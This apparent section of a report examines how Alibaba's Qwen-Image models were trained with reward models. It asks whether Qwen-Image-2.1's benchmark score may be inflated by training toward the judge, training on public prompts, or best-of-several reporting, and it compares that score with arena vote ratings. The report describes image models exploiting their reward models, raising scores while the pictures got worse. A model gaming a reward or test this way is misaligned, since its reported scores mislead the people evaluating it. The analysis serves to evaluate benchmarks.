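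One of their experiments shows how misleading such a score can be. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to get high scores from HPSv3, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer. After 1,000 steps, its HPSv3 score had risen by 33%, but its score for following prompts had fallen by about 14%. A separate judge preferred it to the original model in only 32.9% of comparisons.

#### How Alibaba trained Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

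Alibaba improved Qwen-Image-2.0 with reinforcement learning. The model draws several pictures for the same prompt, other models score them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring models are called reward models. For text-to-image generation, Xu and colleagues used three, all fine-tuned from Qwen models that take in text and images:

| Reward model | What it scores | What it learned from |
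|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Objects and their number, then attributes, positions and actions | Not described |
| Aesthetic | Composition, lighting and texture | People's 1–5 ratings of quality and fidelity |
| Portrait | Faces, skin, hair and body proportions | A separate set of ratings of portraits |

The training combines their scores by comparing each picture with the others made for the same prompt:

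advantage = sum of *w* × (*R* − *μ*) / *σ* over the reward models

Here *R* is the picture's score from one reward model, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores for the group, and *w* is its weight. Suppose a portrait is one standard deviation above the group's average on the portrait reward and half a standard deviation below it on alignment. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its advantage is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so training makes similar pictures more likely. The weights depend on the type of prompt, with the portrait reward counting for more in portraits and alignment for more in typography.

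Xu and colleagues mention Q-Judger only as the judge that tested the model before and after this training. The aesthetic and portrait rewards were trained on ratings that use a different scale from Q-Judger's Fail, Pass and Excel labels. The alignment reward is less clear, because the report doesn't identify its training data. The report gives no evidence that Alibaba used Q-Judger as a reward or trained a reward on its labels, though the labels would have been a convenient source for the alignment reward, since 16 of the benchmark's facets cover alignment.

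The training raised the model's scores on every pillar:

| Pillar | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| Alignment | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Real-world Fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| Creative Generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
| **Overall** | **55.23** | **57.84** | **2.61** |

The trained model's overall score and all five pillar scores match those of Qwen Image 2.0 Pro in May. The two are almost certainly the same model, so Alibaba's fifth place in May already included the benefit of this training.

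The largest gains came on the two pillars without their own reward model. The alignment reward may explain part of this, because correct lettering in a typography prompt would count towards Creative Generation. Scores on Creative Generation also vary more between models. The 6.72-point gain on Creative Generation is 22% of the gap between the best and worst models in May, and the 2.10-point gain on Quality is 21% of the corresponding gap. The pattern doesn't show whether Alibaba trained the model with this test in mind.

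Human votes suggest that the pictures did improve. In a text-to-image arena, where people choose between two pictures without knowing which models made them, the model's rating rose 78 points, from 1115 to 1193. By the usual formula for such ratings, the new version would win about 61% of votes against the old one. The rating rose in all eight categories, most in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91). Xu and colleagues don't name the arena. According to The Decoder, Alibaba cited its own in-house arena when it released Qwen-Image-2.0, so these votes may not be independent of the company.

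Xu and colleagues also saw rewards become misleading in their own experiments. When they trained on all 40 denoising steps, the model learned to exploit the reward models and its pictures got worse within a few rounds. They avoided this by training on only some steps, mainly the early, noisy ones that determine a picture's layout. In another experiment, they switched off guidance throughout training, and reward scores rose steadily while the model lost its ability to imitate styles and draw celebrities.

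#### What is known about Qwen-Image-2.1

Much less is known about how Alibaba trained Qwen-Image-2.1. Cornelißen's summary of the model card covers the model's structure, features and licence but not its training rewards. Alibaba may have reused the three reward models from Qwen-Image-2.0, since the two models are so similar. It could also have used Q-Judger, which was finished at least four months before the September release.

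If Alibaba used Q-Judger as a reward in training, part of Qwen-Image-2.1's score of 60.28 would reflect how well it had learned to make images that Q-Judger rates highly, and its 0.46-point lead over a model without such training would mean very little. This problem wouldn't arise if Alibaba ran Q-Judger only once, on the finished model.

Alibaba could also have used the benchmark to choose which version to release, which is a milder form of training towards the test. The May results imply that random variation in a single score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.37 points. If a developer tests five equally good versions and announces the highest score, that score will be too high by up to 0.4 points on average, almost as much as the September lead. Developers often compare several versions before a release, so this could happen without any intent to mislead. There is no evidence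 that it happened here, and Alibaba could show whether it did by disclosing how it used Q-Judger during development.

### Prompts that anyone can train on

Because the prompts and Q-Judger are public, any developer can now practise on the test. Ban and colleagues describe a simple method that would work, although they used it on other prompts. The model draws eight pictures for each prompt, a scoring system picks the best, and the model trains on the chosen pictures. For Qwen-Image-Bench, this would take 8,000 pictures and 40,000 runs of Q-Judger, which a large company could easily manage.

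Three rounds of that method produced clear gains even without practice on the test prompts. The best of the three versions of FLUX.1-dev, an older downloadable model from Black Forest Labs, scored 0.492 on Arena-T2I Hard, up from 0.446. Practising on the test prompts would probably help more.

Another Alibaba team avoided a related problem by using different prompts for reinforcement learning than for the fine-tuning before it, according to its report, *Wan-Image* (2026). With the same prompts, the model could have earned high rewards by reproducing pictures it had memorised.

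The release date of the prompts may put Nano Banana 2.0 at a disadvantage. Google released that model in February, three months before the prompts became public, so Google could not have trained it on them. Qwen-Image-2.1 came out four months after the prompts, and Alibaba's team had them before they were public. Nothing suggests that Alibaba trained on them deliberately, but they could have entered its training data by accident, for example through pictures that other people generated from the prompts and posted online with the text.

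Seeing the prompts in advance is also less useful here than in a test with fixed answers. A model that has memorised the answer to a maths problem can repeat it, but a prompt for a fashion show or a pixel-art town has no single correct picture. To benefit much, a developer would need good pictures to go with the prompts, and collecting those takes deliberate effort.

Publishing everything also lets outsiders rerun the test on Qwen-Image-2.1, so Alibaba would risk embarrassment if it invented or exaggerated a score. But a rerun would not reveal whether the judge was unfair or the model had been trained on the prompts, because either would produce the same high score again.

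New prompts could reveal such practice, whether from Li and colleagues' planned refresh or from outsiders writing for the same facets. A simple version of the test would compare Qwen-Image-2.1 with Qwen Image 2512, which is also downloadable and came out before the prompts were public. The newer model leads by 8.22 points on the original prompts. If its lead fell to 5 or 6 points on new prompts of similar difficulty, practice on the old ones would be a likely explanation.

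## Evidence from outside Alibaba

Nobody outside Alibaba had tested Qwen-Image-2.1 when it came out. By 29 September, about ten days later, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranked it 18th, based on 5,213 blind comparisons with its rivals. That was twelve places below Nano Banana 2.0, which it had narrowly beaten on Qwen-Image-Bench.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models from many developers, collects votes in a blind arena where people choose between two models' images made from the same prompt. Arena, a separate company with a much larger voting site, also has results for Qwen-Image-2.1. Votes from AI Arena don't count as outside evidence because Alibaba runs it.

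### How votes become a rating

Software turns all of an arena's votes into one rating per model. These ratings are often called Elo, after the inventor of the chess system they come from, and the difference between two of them gives the chance of winning a vote:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Suppose model A is 78 points ahead of model B, the amount Qwen-Image-2.0 gained from extra training on human preferences. Then 10^(−78/400) is 0.638, and 1/1.638 is 0.61, so A should win about 61% of votes. Conversely, if A wins 610 of 1,000 votes against B, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(610/390), or 78 points.

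In chess, both players' ratings change a little after each game, and they change more when the result is surprising. Arenas can instead calculate the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. Two models can then get comparable ratings without being compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same models.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so an arena needs a reference point. Artificial Analysis fixes FLUX.2 dev at 1000. A model rated 1100 should win 64% of votes against FLUX.2 dev.

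### The ratings from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis rates image editing separately in its *Image Editing Leaderboard*, where voters compare two edits of the same picture made with the same instruction. The table gives both sets of ratings with 95% margins of error. The "vote share" columns show estimates, from the formula above, of how often Qwen-Image-2.1 would beat each model.

| Model | Text-to-image rating | Qwen-Image-2.1's vote share | Editing rating | Qwen-Image-2.1's vote share |
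|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | 1195 ±9 | 28% | 1181 ±8 | 35% |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 1171 ±9 | 31% | 1122 ±8 | 43% |
| Nano Banana 2.0 (Google) | 1124 ±8 | 37% | 1108 ±8 | 45% |
| Muse Image (Meta) | 1112 ±10 | 39% | 1117 ±8 | 44% |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 1105 ±9 | 40% | 1102 ±8 | 46% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 1100 ±8 | 41% | 1099 ±8 | 46% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro (Alibaba) | 1088 ±10 | 42% | 1076 ±8 | 50% |
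| Qwen-Image-3.0 (Alibaba) | 1076 ±10 | 44% | 1054 ±9 | 53% |
| **Qwen-Image-2.1** (Alibaba) | **1035 ±10** | | **1074 ±9** | |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro (Alibaba) | 1029 ±9 | 51% | 1016 ±8 | 58% |
| FLUX.2 dev (Black Forest Labs) | 1000 | 55% | 1000 | 60% |

Nano Banana 2.0 leads Qwen-Image-2.1 by 89 points in text-to-image generation. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin of error on that lead is about 13 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Given that margin, Nano Banana 2.0 should win between 61% and 64% of votes. People would still choose Qwen-Image-2.1's picture more than a third of the time, so someone who tries both models on a few prompts could easily think Qwen-Image-2.1 is better.

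The comparison with Meta was unclear at launch but can now be made for one model, Muse Image, from July 2026. It is 77 points ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 in text-to-image generation and 43 ahead in editing. The word "competitive" in Martindale's headline is generous for text-to-image generation but reasonable for editing. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 is 70 points ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 in text-to-image generation, but the older GPT Image 1 is 25 points behind.

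Artificial Analysis's text-to-image ratings support the claim that Qwen-Image-2.1 is the best downloadable model. It has the highest rating of the models that Artificial Analysis marks as having open weights. Ideogram 4.0, at its Quality setting, is second at 1011 ±7. FLUX.2 dev and Z-Image Turbo, which the May results left out, are rated 1000 and 941.

#### Better at editing than at drawing

Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 2.44 points higher than Qwen Image 2.0 Pro on Qwen-Image-Bench, but its text-to-image rating from voters on Artificial Analysis is only 6 points higher. That gap is well within the margins of error and means the newer model would win about 51% of votes between the two. It rated higher than a March version of Qwen Image 2.0, which Artificial Analysis lists separately at 961.

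In editing, Qwen-Image-2.1 scores 58 points higher than Qwen Image 2.0 Pro and about the same as the closed Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro. It trails Nano Banana 2.0 by 34 points, a much smaller gap than in text-to-image. The clearest improvement measured outside Alibaba is therefore in editing, which Qwen-Image-Bench doesn't test. For retouching product photos, Qwen-Image-2.1 is a stronger candidate than its text-to-image rating suggests.

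### Agreement with Qwen-Image-Bench

Votes and Q-Judger agree closely on earlier models, which weakens the defence of Alibaba's result that they measure different things. Artificial Analysis has ratings for 17 of the 18 models in the May results, if its Seedream 5.0 Lite is the Seedream 5.0 that Li and colleagues tested. The other model, Kling Image 2.1, has no entry under that name.

The first five models come in the same order in both rankings. Across all 17, the Spearman correlation is 0.97, higher than the 0.91 between Q-Judger and Alibaba's senior reviewers for the same models. This is good evidence that Qwen-Image-Bench ranked those models fairly, and it comes from voters Alibaba didn't choose.

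Qwen-Image-2.1 doesn't fit the pattern. It would be second on Qwen-Image-Bench but fifth in the votes, behind both Nano Banana models and GPT Image 1.5. A straight line through the 17 earlier models shows how unusual this is. On that line, each benchmark point is worth about 17 rating points:

| Model | Qwen-Image-Bench score | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
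| GPT Image 2 | 64.69 | 1178 | 1171 | −7 |
| **Qwen-Image-2.1** | **60.28** | **1102** | **1035** | **−67** |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 59.82 | 1094 | 1124 | +30 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 59.65 | 1091 | 1105 | +14 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 59.45 | 1088 | 1100 | +12 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 57.84 | 1060 | 1029 | −31 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 57.22 | 1049 | 1009 | −40 |
| Qwen Image 2512 | 52.06 | 961 | 998 | +37 |
| Qwen Image | 49.23 | 912 | 888 | −24 |

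The 17 models' ratings are typically about 24 points above or below the line, and none is more than about 40 points away. Qwen-Image-2.1's rating of 1035 is 67 points below it. That rating would normally go with a benchmark score of about 56.4, nearly four points lower than the one Alibaba reported.

Language could explain a little of this, because the voters' prompts may have been mostly in English. But even the largest change between Chinese and English in May, 1.04 points, corresponds to only about 18 rating points.

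Voters' tastes could explain more of the shortfall. Seedream 5.0, which has the largest shortfall of the earlier models, was strong on Creative Generation in May, but voters may care more about how a picture looks than about whether a storyboard has the right number of panels. If Qwen-Image-2.1 has a similar balance of skills, its rating would be lower for the same reason. But Qwen Image 2.0 Pro was already 31 points below the line, so voters' tastes would also have to explain why the shortfall more than doubled with Qwen-Image-2.1.

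How Artificial Analysis ran the model might also have affected the results. The site lists no API for Qwen-Image-2.1, so it probably generated the images from the downloaded weights, and a poorly chosen number of sampling steps or guidance scale would have made them worse. The good editing result makes a serious set-up mistake less likely.

The remaining explanation is that Alibaba's score is too high. This kind of gap would appear if a model's developers had trained it with Q-Judger or on the benchmark's prompts, or had reported only the best score from several versions. The ratings don't show which of these happened, if any, and the cause could be innocent. But given the ratings, it is hard to argue that Qwen-Image-2.1 generally makes better images than Nano Banana 2.0.

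Rerunning Qwen-Image-Bench on both models would be a more direct check. The 1,000 pictures from Nano Banana 2.0 would cost only $67 at the price Artificial Analysis lists.

### Arena's results in November

Votes on Arena's site also support the claim about open weights. Arena (2026) ranked Qwen-Image-2.1 the best open model for art prompts on 29 November, on a text-to-image page that listed 953,510 votes and 88 models. Arena also ranked it the best open model for editing on 16 November.

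Arena gives Qwen-Image-2.1's rating as a percentage of the leader's, which makes the model look closer than it is. For art prompts, it had 86% of the rating of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, which led with 1422. That is about 1223, or 199 points behind, and a model that far behind would lose about three in four votes against the leader. In editing, it had 90% of the leader's 1519, so it would be about 150 points behind and lose seven in ten votes.

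Its position on the main text-to-image board is less certain. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings from a Chinese technology site, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered that board in the last week of November. It came 11th, the highest place of any Chinese model, with 1296 points. Qwen-Image-2.1 and every other Alibaba model were therefore below 11th.

By then Google also had a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, which ranked ninth in Arena's editing ranking with 1427 points. If Qwen-Image-2.1 had about 1367 points there, Nano Banana 2.1 would win roughly 59% of votes between them. A comparison with Nano Banana 2.0 would therefore be less useful to a company choosing between Alibaba and Google at the end of 2026 than it was in September.

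### What the votes can miss

Voters usually judge a pair of pictures by eye and may not check facts. If a prompt asks for a diagram of a heart, an attractive drawing with two valves swapped could beat a plainer one that is correct. A misspelled headline is easy to spot, but few voters would read every line of a crowded restaurant menu. Q-Judger has specific questions about world knowledge and text accuracy, so a model could improve its scores on both without gaining many votes.

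Votes also don't show why people prefer one picture to another. Artificial Analysis' 5,213 comparisons show that people liked Qwen-Image-2.1's pictures less than Nano Banana 2.0's, but a developer couldn't tell from the ratings whether to work on hands, lighting or composition. IT之家 warns that Arena's figures reflect users' subjective preferences and don't measure absolute ability. It also advises against comparing ratings from different leaderboards and treats differences within the margin of error as ties.

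The choice of voters can greatly affect a model's ranking. In June 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* used votes from the public, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was third with 1265 points, 10 ahead of Nano Banana 2.0. By late September, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was 28th, 104 points behind Nano Banana 2.0. Nano Banana 2.0's expected share of head-to-head votes between the two had risen from 49% to 65%.

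Between the two dates, Artificial Analysis seems to have changed who votes. Its editing ratings now combine votes from paid participants recruited through Prolific with public votes cast before 2026. The text-to-image ratings probably changed in the same way. HiDream's model was also new in June, which may have made its early rating unreliable. The 89-point gap between Nano Banana 2.0 and Qwen-Image-2.1 could be noticeably different with other voters or prompts, even though the published margins of error are small.

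The size of GPT Image 2's lead has varied as well. Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026) reported in April that GPT Image 2 led Arena's rankings by more than 240 points, the largest gap in the leaderboard's history. That would mean winning about 80% of votes. In Artificial Analysis's September ratings, it was only 47 points ahead of Nano Banana 2.0, which would mean an expected 57% of votes. Both arenas ranked it ahead of Google's models, as Qwen-Image-Bench did in May.

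Professionals can judge whether an image suits a particular job, which a quick vote doesn't capture. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which 13 production professionals evaluated several leading models. They tested Qwen Image 2, not Qwen-Image-2.1, although the article appeared five days after the newer model's release. They found GPT Image 2 best for precise commercial work but slow, Nano Banana 2.0 suited to fast iteration, and Qwen Image 2 suited to controlled editing.

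Everypixel, the company behind the test, offers image generation itself, and its panel of 13 people was small. Still, its findings on Alibaba's earlier model are consistent with the later ratings, in which Qwen-Image-2.1 comes closer to Google's models in editing than in generating pictures from scratch. Rebules concludes that professionals should choose a model based on the next task an image needs, and that many already use several models in one project.
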